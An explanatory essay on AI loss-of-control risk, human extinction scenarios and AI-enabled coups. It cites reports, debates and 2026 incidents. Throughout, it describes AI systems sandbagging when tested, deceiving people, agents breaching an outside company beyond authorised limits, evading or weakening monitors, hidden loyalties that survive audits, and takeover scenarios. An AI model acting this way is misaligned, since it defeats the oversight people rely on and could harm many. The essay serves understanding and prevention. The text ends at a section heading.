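If people succeeded at each of the four tasks 90% of the time, they would stop a dangerous system only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the system misbehaved repeatedly and gave them five independent chances to stop it, they would miss all five only about 0.5% of the time (0.34⁵). But real chances are rarely independent. For example, if the monitoring software has a blind spot, the same behaviour can get past it all five times.

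### What a system would need to escape control

The fullest official assessment of this risk is by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared in February with advice from experts whom more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated. Its authors found that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". They list seven abilities that a system might need:

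- acting as an agent, which includes carrying out long plans in spite of obstacles;
- deceiving people, for instance about its own aims;
- inferring what people believe and intend;
- situational awareness, such as knowing that it is in a test;
- getting around monitoring or disabling it;
- persuading people to do things;
- copying itself and adapting so that it keeps running.

A system would have to use several of these abilities together, over a long time and outside the laboratory, and experts disagree about which combination would be enough. As of February, researchers had seen these abilities mostly in rudimentary forms, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves.

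A system with these abilities would still need a tendency to use them against people and a position from which it could do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe that position in terms of how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that manages cloud computers could do harm in ways that a customer-service chatbot could not.

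Part of this assessment soon became outdated. It put the doubling time for the length of task that agents can complete at seven months, about twice METR's November estimate. By September, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) presented the February finding alongside newer cases of agents acting on their own. The finding probably still holds, since no developer has permanently lost control of a system. But it rested partly on agents being unable to work for long without help, and they have become much better at working alone.

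### Detecting the behaviour

An AI company can watch its systems far more closely than an employer can watch staff. The models run on computers the company controls, so it can record what they write and do, and inspect their internal activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that does both. Simple detectors check the internal activity behind every piece of text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is expensive, and before August 2026 OpenAI had not monitored all the training and test runs in which models used tools.

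The main threat to detection is concealment, because a system has a reason to hide aims that its developers would correct. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Developers can penalise such behaviour in training, but this can also teach a model to produce output that monitoring misses. A model might therefore pass a safety test only because it recognised the test.

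In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because testing had found problems with the model's behaviour. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that, according to the company's head of safety systems, the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking back. The concerns came from researchers inside the company, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

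This is good evidence that a company can stop a model that misbehaves openly in tests. It reveals little about models that behave well only when they recognise a test. Cancelling a launch mainly prevents harm after release, and a model can also do harm while its developer is still testing it.

### Recognising the danger

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents went outside their authorised limits and intruded on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, after staff had seen warning signs and decided that they didn't need to stop the test. The company had noticed the signs but had not recognised how serious they were. OpenAI later wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response.

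The mistake looks simpler in hindsight than it was, because most alarms about rare dangers are false. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of dangerous sessions and 1% of harmless ones, and one session in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million sessions, it will flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones, along with 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and staff who have just dismissed 99 alarms may well dismiss the next.

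Repeated near misses can also make a danger seem normal. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA had found damage on earlier flights to the kind of seal that failed. Each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable. AI companies may be in a similar position. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during tests. If such incidents keep ending without serious harm, people may stop treating them as warnings.

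Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the AI's developer does. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence four days later that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Victims have good reason to raise the alarm, but if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own computers, there would have been no outside victim to do so.

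Agreeing on warning signs beforehand can make them less ambiguous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking abilities that would come before a loss of control, such as an AI's ability to resist shutdown or copy itself without human help. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A pause therefore no longer depends on someone being convinced of the danger. The rule will be harder to keep if most pauses turn out to be unnecessary.

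### Deciding to act

Someone who recognises a possible danger still has to decide whether stopping the system is worth the cost. On a simple view, they should stop it when p × L > C, where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss if they do nothing, and C is the cost of stopping. If a pause costs $10 million and an attack would cost $1 billion, pausing is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%. When the possible loss is human extinction, a far smaller probability would justify a pause.

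But the company bears C itself, while much of L falls on other people. Competition raises C further, because customers may go to a rival during the pause. In 2025 OpenAI wrote in its safety framework that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

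Military competition could discourage a shutdown more than commercial competition does, because a government may believe that pausing too readily would lose it a war, not just money. A government that relies on AI to detect missiles or direct drones might suspect the system of misbehaving but fear that switching it off would invite an attack.

Even so, OpenAI accepted considerable delays after the Hugging Face incident. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Because these decisions followed a public embarrassment, they are weaker evidence of what a company would do about an ambiguous alarm that nobody outside had heard about. OpenAI has since promised to argue for international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. That promise is only a beginning,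 but an agreement would help with the competitive problem, because nobody would have to stop alone.

Governments can also act, and in June 2026 the US government did so very quickly. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it could transfer its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. After two weeks of negotiation (Bove, 2026), the government relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable on 1 July. An official told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that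 the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

A government can take a leading company's best models away from the public within a day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the US government was worried that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia might misuse the models. Rivalry was a reason to act in that case, but it would be a reason to keep a system running if the danger came from the system itself. The episode is strong evidence that the US government can intervene, but much weaker evidence that it would do so against a system it needed.

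### The off switch

Many people's first response is that someone could just switch the system off, and for today's systems this is a good answer. The most capable models run on large numbers of specialised chips in buildings that people own, guard and supply with electricity. OpenAI paused many of its research runs immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's models did nothing to prevent their withdrawal.

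Sienicki and Sienicki give reasons why an off switch might not be enough. People have to detect the problem before they use the switch, the system may be running in many places, and people may depend on it. Each of these difficulties could get worse with time.

Cutting the power stops the computers in one building. If copies of a system run in several countries, the authorities in all of them have to act, including any that doubt the warning or see an advantage in waiting. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers may hold a copy, and nobody can recall them all. Such a model isn't necessarily dangerous, but if it were, its developer could not stop it alone.

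Stopping a system also doesn't get rid of it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which halts the incident, from neutralising the threat. If people turn the networks back on while copies of a hostile system are still stored on them, they face the same threat again. They would first have to search a great many machines for copies, while businesses and hospitals went without the networks.

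People might not switch off an AI system if going without it would be too disruptive. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Most organisations recovered within days, but they only had to repair their old systems, not learn to work without them. A hospital that had used AI for years to schedule its staff and order its drugs might no longer employ anyone who knew how to do either. Dependence could also spread slowly through a society, with no incident to make people notice it.

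Gruetzemacher concludes that preparing for a shutdown makes leaders more likely to authorise one, because they would know that people will still have food, medicine and power. He thinks such preparations are politically easier to achieve than a pause in AI development. They would also help in a storm or a cyberattack, so governments have a reason to pay for them even if they doubt the danger from AI.

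Some incidents could happen faster than people can make decisions. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when certain readings leave the safe range. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit-breakers for accidents, such as groups of AI agents competing so fast that they exhaust an electricity supply. Breaking the connection between the agents ends this kind of accident, but a hostile system could adapt to the circuit-breaker, so for hostile systems he proposes increasingly drastic measures, ending with the shutdown of the power grid. A response plan would be useless in cases where people could never regain control, and the only defence is to make such cases impossible beforehand.

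### Learning from small failures

Societies have often made dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system through which crews could report such mistakes to NASA, so that other airlines could learn from them.

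AI companies have begun to do something similar. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its monitoring and security, published a technical report and let in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR wants investigators to have much more access in future. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

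One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that OpenAI had imposed extremely restrictive terms, and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after an American air crash. The comparison is reasonable because the NTSB does not need an airline's permission to investigate. If an AI company decides who investigates it and what they may see, other companies could repeat its mistakes.

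Even with such access, lessons from aviation may not carry over. After a plane crash, people can still make later flights safer. They could not correct later AI systems in the same way if the first large failure were a permanent loss of control. Aircraft also change slowly, so what engineers learn from one crash usually applies to planes still flying ten years later. An AI company, however, may have replaced a model before investigators finish studying it.

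Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, thinks the next warning may be harder to see. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the attack seemed to her more than halfway from the cheating people knew of six months earlier to a complete takeover by AI. She expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. If the company then relied on them for its security and for building their successors, they could weaken the monitoring and get newer models to cooperate with them. The agents in July did not try very hard to hide from people, but later ones might, and a company might also keep quiet about what it found.

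Her figure is a personal impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The remaining steps may be much harder than the earlier ones. One reader asked how a takeover would happen and doubted that most of the possible methods would be available in six months. Another asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on computers with no outside connection. If ordinary carelessness explains most of what happened, better security should prevent many similar incidents. But the researchers who spoke to Axios say that security controls alone will not prevent them as agents improve, and customers will still want agents connected to other systems.

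Unlike repairing a crack in an aircraft wing, training a model not to misbehave can make remaining problems harder to find. The training may remove the misbehaviour or only the signs of it, and both outcomes look like progress. Researchers can partly check for this by training a model to hide something and asking a separate team to find it. However, a secret that people invented may be easier to find than one that a more capable system developed by itself.

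## Could an AI-caused disaster kill every human being?

An AI system that nobody managed to stop could cause the worst disaster in history and still leave millions of people alive. Human extinction, which leaves no one alive anywhere, is only one form of existential catastrophe, but it is the one that the 2023 statement named and that Gary Marcus says nobody has properly explained. People often blur the difference between extinction and other catastrophes. Some who estimate the probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, while others include a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

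Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an argument that AI could cause a lesser disaster does not establish that it could cause extinction, because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. If every electricity grid failed permanently, a city of ten million would run short of water within days, but a family that farms by hand in the highlands of New Guinea would have a much better chance of surviving.

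### The last few thousand people

If a disaster kills a share f of N people, then N × (1 − f) survive. For a world population of about 8 billion, this gives:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Killing 90% of humanity would leave roughly as many people as were alive in 1750. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (*Scientific American*, 2025) that even a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 people, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.99995% of humanity.

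The formula leaves out where the survivors are. If 800,000 people survived in bands of 20 that never met, many bands would die out after one bad harvest or for lack of partners. But disasters kill unevenly, which improves the species' chance of surviving. The 1918 influenza killed about a fifth of the people in Western Samoa, while neighbouring American Samoa kept ships away and recorded no deaths.

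*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the research on what could kill everyone. One study it cites estimates that European diseases killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, who nevertheless have millions of descendants today. Another uses the long survival of the genus *Homo* to calculate that natural hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in any given year. Because that calculation relies on past survival, it has little bearing on a danger our ancestors never faced, such as advanced AI.

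### What the RAND team tried to disprove

Vermeer doubted that AI could cause extinction, so he proposed that RAND investigate. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". A single such scenario would refute it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a disaster that left survivors. Then they examined three threats commonly regarded as existential.

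The team judged nuclear war the least likely of the three to kill everyone. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, and the team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched them all. People are too spread out for the explosions to kill everyone directly. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Climate scientists disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. In the more severe of the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, a war between the United States and Russia would kill more than 5 billion people, leaving about 3 billion alive.

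The team's reassurance rests entirely on how many people would survive such a war, not on any finding that AI was unlikely to start one. They looked at three ways it might: a government could give AI a part in the decision to launch, AI could deceive the people who decide, or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from a group that campaigns on the subject, notes that RAND took the second and third of these seriously.

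Engineered disease worried the team more. No natural plague has come close to killing everyone, but they thought someone could probably engineer diseases that would, and that AI could help spread them worldwide. An attacker's main obstacle would be reaching every community that cut itself off, as American Samoa did. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility". Other researchers disagree about how likely it is. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, two experts call the chance of extinction from an engineered disease extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk for the coming century at 1 in 30.

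The third threat was deliberate climate change. The team thought ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the report calls this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team could not see clearly what AI would contribute.

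Production on that scale would be very hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a gas banned by international treaty, and within a year others had traced much of it to eastern China. That amount is a tiny fraction of what the RAND scenario needs. But the emissions had been rising for about five years before anyone reported them, so the monitoring is sensitive but slow.

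The team concluded that an AI system would need all four of the following to cause extinction by any of these means:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without people, since it would have to deal with survivors after society had collapsed.

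Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult to bring about. He also thinks people might create an AI system with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to, and that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all. He opposes shutting AI development down because it would sacrifice large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Instead, he recommends reducing nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research.

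The study's findings are mixed, though people often cite it as reassurance. A sceptical team looked for a physical means of killing everyone and found one that would work and another that might. The case against extinction therefore rests on how hard those means would be to use, which depends on how capable and well-connected AI systems become. The study also doesn't fully support Vermeer's advice against a shutdown, because the team estimated neither the probability of extinction nor the value of AI's benefits.

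### Who would keep the power on?

The ability to run without people is the furthest from anything that exists. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers based their argument on this gap in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published in the magazine *Noema* soon after the 2023 statement. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, then describe "checkpoints", developments that would have to come before extinction and that people would notice in time to intervene. (Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which sells AI.)

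Richards and colleagues argue that one species drives another extinct by competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment, and that none of these describes AI at present. AI systems cannot physically hunt anyone, and their effect on the climate depends on what people build. They do not compete with us for energy and materials because we supply them, along with the chips and the repairs. A superintelligence would presumably realise this, the argument goes, and would protect humanity just as humanity ought to protect the plants that make its oxygen.

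The RAND report supports the point about upkeep. In its disease scenario, the infrastructure that AI runs on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Even a human attacker with no wish to survive would face this obstacle. A cult that used AI to start a plague would lose its AI when the power failed, while isolated communities were still alive.

An AI system that depended on people could still kill most of them. Humans have always needed plants and have still cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age. A system that needed electricians would have a reason to keep electricians, their families and the people who fed them alive, but it would not have the same reason to keep 8 billion people alive. Dependence on people also would not deter a system that misjudged how much help it needed, or one whose goal did not require it to survive.

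Richards and colleagues say they would change their minds if people automated the entire supply chain, from mines to data centres, because a superintelligence might then decide that humans were superfluous. They expect such automation to take a very long time and to offer many chances to stop. But those chances may be hard to recognise. When a chip factory manages to run its night shift without staff, for example, its owners will see this as a success, and their competitors will try to do the same.

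### When AI could do without people

In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discussed when AI might become "self-sufficient", Cotra's term for AI that could maintain itself and keep growing even if a plague killed every human. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

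They disagree partly about how many robots the job would take. Suppose manufacturers build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After n years they will have built 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1), which is about 10 million after 10 years and 164 million after 14. Cotra talks of millions of robots, so her decade is just long enough. Lee talks of 100 million to a billion, which would take 14 to 17 years at the same rate, even if no robot wore out.

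Lee doubts that the doubling has begun. He thinks today's humanoids have far cruder hands than people do and break too often. A robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor will not replace a miner. He recalls that six years earlier he visited a company whose delivery robots worked well on pavements. He expected to see them everywhere soon, but they are still uncommon. Cotra replies that software holds robots back more than their bodies do, and software has been improving much faster.

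They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and the textbooks, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on the work of semiconductor technicians because it would be profitable, and expects later systems to be good at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. She adds that a superintelligence might invent a different technology that doesn't require humanoid robots. Lee grants that this could happen but thinks it might take decades.

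The number in their debate that matters most for extinction is how many people a mostly automated economy would still need. Lee can imagine an AI system directing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can replace them, if the workers would put up with it. He thinks it would need tens of millions of people, because someone has to be on site when a machine jams at a mine in Chile. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough. An AI system that needed 40 million people could survive the deaths of 99.5% of humanity, but it would have to keep alive far more people than the species needs to recover. If it needed only 4,000, its dependence on them would offer hardly any protection against extinction.

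A long record supports Lee's doubts about robots, and a 10-year forecast will be right only if several difficult things go well at once. But the forecasts differ much more on when AI could do without people than on whether it could. If Lee's median is right, people now in their twenties could still be alive when that happens.

### An opponent that keeps trying

People who survive an asteroid strike can start to rebuild, but an AI system trying to kill everyone could look for survivors and attack again. A high chance of surviving one disaster therefore offers little assurance against an opponent that persists. Suppose 1,000 isolated communities each have an even chance of surviving any one attempt to destroy them. One attempt leaves about 500 communities, ten leave about one (1,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.98), and after twenty the chance that any remain is about one in a thousand. Real communities would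 learn from each attack, so their odds would not stay at one half.

Humans eradicated smallpox this way. A vaccine existed from 1796, but the disease survived in scattered pockets until the World Health Organization sent teams to search village by village and vaccinate everyone around each case. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977. Hunting down people would be much harder, because a virus cannot plan or choose to hide, and the vaccination teams had the support of nearly every government. It would also require an AI system that could keep working in a ruined world, which again raises the question of upkeep.

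The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND made a more basic mistake by assuming that an AI would kill people before taking control. Conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. In May 1940, German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. An AI system that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

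Losing control to an AI system would not make nuclear weapons any deadlier, and one reader objected that raising it changes the subject, because RAND had deliberately asked about means of extinction. But losing control could make those means harder to survive. People in the RAND scenarios survive in large part because they are free to respond. They isolate themselves, move towards the poles and notice strange gases in the air. People under the control of an AI system might not be able to do any of this.

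The Dutch example has a weakness, since Germany already had an army in the country. But the Dutch got their country back after five years because foreign armies drove the Germans out, and humanity has no foreign armies to call on. The Observatory's argument moves most of the difficulty from killing everyone to taking control, and it still requires a reason for a system that already had control to kill everyone.

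### Losing a habitat

A powerful AI system might alter the Earth for its own purposes and kill people through indifference, which ÓhÉigeartaigh describes as the scenario most directly linked to human extinction. People unintentionally wiped out the Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on San Francisco's sand dunes, in a similar way. They built houses and streets where the dunes were, and by the early 1940s the butterfly was extinct. Richards and colleagues give an older example of unintended extinction, though they cite it to show that the cleverer side does not always win. Some 370 million years ago, the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three quarters of all species.

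This argument does not depend on an AI system having extinction as its objective, which RAND treated as a requirement. RAND examined three threats, all of which somebody would have to direct at humanity. Its finding that extinction could not happen by accident therefore does not cover a world in which machines gradually take over the farmland.

But people also protect animals, and an AI system might protect us. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt asks how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took effectively all power. If the systems did not care about people at all, he thinks everyone would die, probably as a by-product of rapid industrial growth. But keeping people alive might delay that growth by less than a month and take under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually use, so even a very slight preference for human survival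 might be enough.

A slight preference for keeping people alive might not save them, however. AI systems racing one another might be unable to accept the delay. A system might also be impatient, or never act on so weak a preference. Greenblatt puts the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at about 25%. Industrial growth accounts for most of this (15 percentage points). Takeovers that kill people on the way to power add 5 points, and AI systems that want people dead add 4. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die after a takeover is roughly half (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

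These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls them low-effort notes. The most important is the chance that the systems would care a little, which he puts at perhaps 85%. One reader who found the reasoning sensible put that chance no higher than 10–15%. Because two people who share a framework disagree so widely, the 25% is best read as an argument that extinction would not automatically follow a takeover.

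Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees about the pattern of deaths. He thinks people would probably fight back rather than die passively while factories spread around them, and he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. The butterfly could not resist the builders, so the analogy makes extinction look too easy. Whether resistance would help depends on how much power people still had when it began.

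### Several disasters at once

The RAND team treated its three threats separately but recognised that an attacker might combine them. No single threat would then have to kill nearly everybody. If two disasters each killed 99% of the people then alive, 800,000 would survive (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.01). A third such disaster would leave 8,000.

The multiplication is valid only if surviving one disaster makes no difference to someone's chances in the next. The true number of survivors would be higher if a remote island that protected people from the first disaster also protected them from the second, and lower if the first left them hungry, ill and without medicine. The RAND report stresses this kind of vulnerability, and warns that a small population could survive an attack but die in a later natural disaster. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck when huge volcanic eruptions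 had already put the world under strain. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that disease is likelier to contribute to extinction alongside other causes than to cause it alone. Even so, he writes that "total human extinction remains a very high bar" for several threats together.

### Five kinds of killing

Not every scenario needs an AI system that wants to kill. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wrote their paper for people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask "But how?" Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who announced in 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, as Gowers recounts. They sort scenarios in which all or almost all humans die by who intended to kill, and tell a story for each class:

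- Nobody intends to kill. Robots come to do nearly all the work and much of the buying, solar panels become more profitable than crops, and people starve.
- A state intends to kill. Countries program fleets of drones to answer any attack automatically, and small clashes escalate into a world war.
- An institution, such as a company, intends to kill. A robotics firm fighting its own government releases a disease for which only the firm has a vaccine. It hopes to bargain, and the bargaining fails.
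- A few individuals intend to kill. People who want humanity dead rehearse their attack in a simulated world until they have worked out the problems.
- An AI system intends to kill. AI systems that have seized power build an economy run by robots, then use all living things, people included, as raw material.

Each scenario goes into the first class that fits, so every possible case belongs to exactly one class. The list is therefore logically complete, but it doesn't show which classes are likely. Critch and Tsimerman offer the stories as possibilities to prevent, not as forecasts. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates because nobody is killed in that case.

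Their word "intentional" is broader than RAND's requirement of an objective to cause extinction. It covers a war that spreads and kills everyone, even if the state that started it meant to destroy only one enemy army. The RAND team would call extinction implausible in that case because nobody is trying to reach the last survivors.

The stories' endings support this. Most people starve in the first story, the drone war kills almost everyone, and the company's disease kills most people. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. The individuals' attack kills "most or all", but it is unclear from the story how the attack would reach the remotest places. Only the AI systems in the last story clearly have both the means and a reason to keep killing until no one is left, and they begin only after their robots have made human workers unnecessary.

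## Could a small group use AI to take power permanently?

Machines that made human workers unnecessary could cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone if they obeyed a small group that wanted to rule everyone else. The motive needs no special explanation, since people have always tried to seize power. It is uncertain whether AI would make a seizure much easier and whether the group's rule could last forever.

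### People who can refuse

In March 1920 a brigade of German paramilitaries marched into Berlin, the elected government fled, and a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. But he could not govern because senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut off the city's water, gas and electricity. He gave up after four days.

Every ruler depends in this way on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders without openly rebelling. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, many soldiers moved slowly, and enough members got inside to vote the decree down within three hours. Refusal does not always protect the law, since the German army's commanders had also refused to fire on Kapp's men. But the possibility of refusal makes seizing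 power risky, because nobody can be sure beforehand who will obey.

AI that did these people's work would remove this check unless someone built a replacement into the AI. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 will obey about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, with the same 90% chance of obeying but all deciding alike, all 20 will obey 90% of the time. Real commanders watch one another, so a few early refusals can spread, as can obedience. A model that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better check than the commanders because a leader could not find a more obedient copy, though the leader could have the model retrained or buy a different one.

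AI might also help dictators govern well. The ablest general is often the one best placed to lead a coup, so dictators have usually preferred loyal subordinates to competent ones, which has led to bad decisions. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes two solutions that he and the security expert Bruce Schneier set out in *Foreign Affairs*. AI could monitor officials more closely, or it could replace them. China tried monitoring with its Zero Trust system, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Officials who had already lost their jobs to software would not have the power to force such a reversal.

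### Three ways AI could enable a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, examine how a few people could use AI to overthrow a government, including a democratic one. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at work such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. They identify three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

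A head of state who replaced soldiers and civil servants with personally loyal AI systems would no longer need many people's cooperation. Each replacement might look legitimate, because governments expect their staff to follow instructions. The difference between the AI systems and the people they replaced would appear only when the leader gave an order that those people would have refused.

A hidden loyalty makes an AI system serve one person or group while it seems to serve its users. Someone with enough influence over how a company trains its models might plant one. Governments and armies that adopted those models would then rely on AI systems loyal to someone else. Davidson and colleagues worry that such a loyalty could spread, because AI systems that help to build their successors might pass it on. A plotter would not need to control a whole army, since some past coups succeeded with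 a few battalions while the other forces stayed out. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who examine a model only from the outside can miss a narrow loyalty that researchers have planted. A loyalty broad enough to support a coup might be harder to hide.

Exclusive access matters most if one company or government agency gets far ahead. A few people inside it could then set the equivalent of millions of experts to work on a plan while their opponents had only human staff. They might develop weapons that nobody else could counter, or find ways to gain control through existing institutions.

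Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against all three. They say developers and governments should adopt rules that forbid AI systems to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and should train the systems to follow the law even when a leader tells them not to. Independent experts should look for hidden loyalties, and companies should protect training from tampering by intruders and by their own senior staff. Companies should also disclose what their models can do and share powerful capabilities among several bodies that can oversee each other. Armies should buy AI from more than one supplier. Davidson and colleagues advise countries against centralizing AI development in one project, but say that any country that does so should design the project so that no small group can take it over.

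The military safeguards have a precedent in nuclear weapons, which also put overwhelming force under the control of a few people. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) takes three principles from nuclear command. First, the force should act only on genuine orders. Second, any one hacked or corrupted part of the command network should be able to reach only a fraction of the force. Third, the person at the top should need someone else's agreement, or the systems below should refuse orders that break narrow rules, such as a requirement that orders be legal.

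Commanders have good reason to accept the first two principles, because both protect their control. They often resist a check on their orders, and Torges points out that introducing one usually requires their agreement. The United States, for instance, still lets its president order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. A safeguard against a coup by the commander is therefore easiest to introduce when the commander doesn't want to stage one or does not yet hold office.

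### A president who stops needing people

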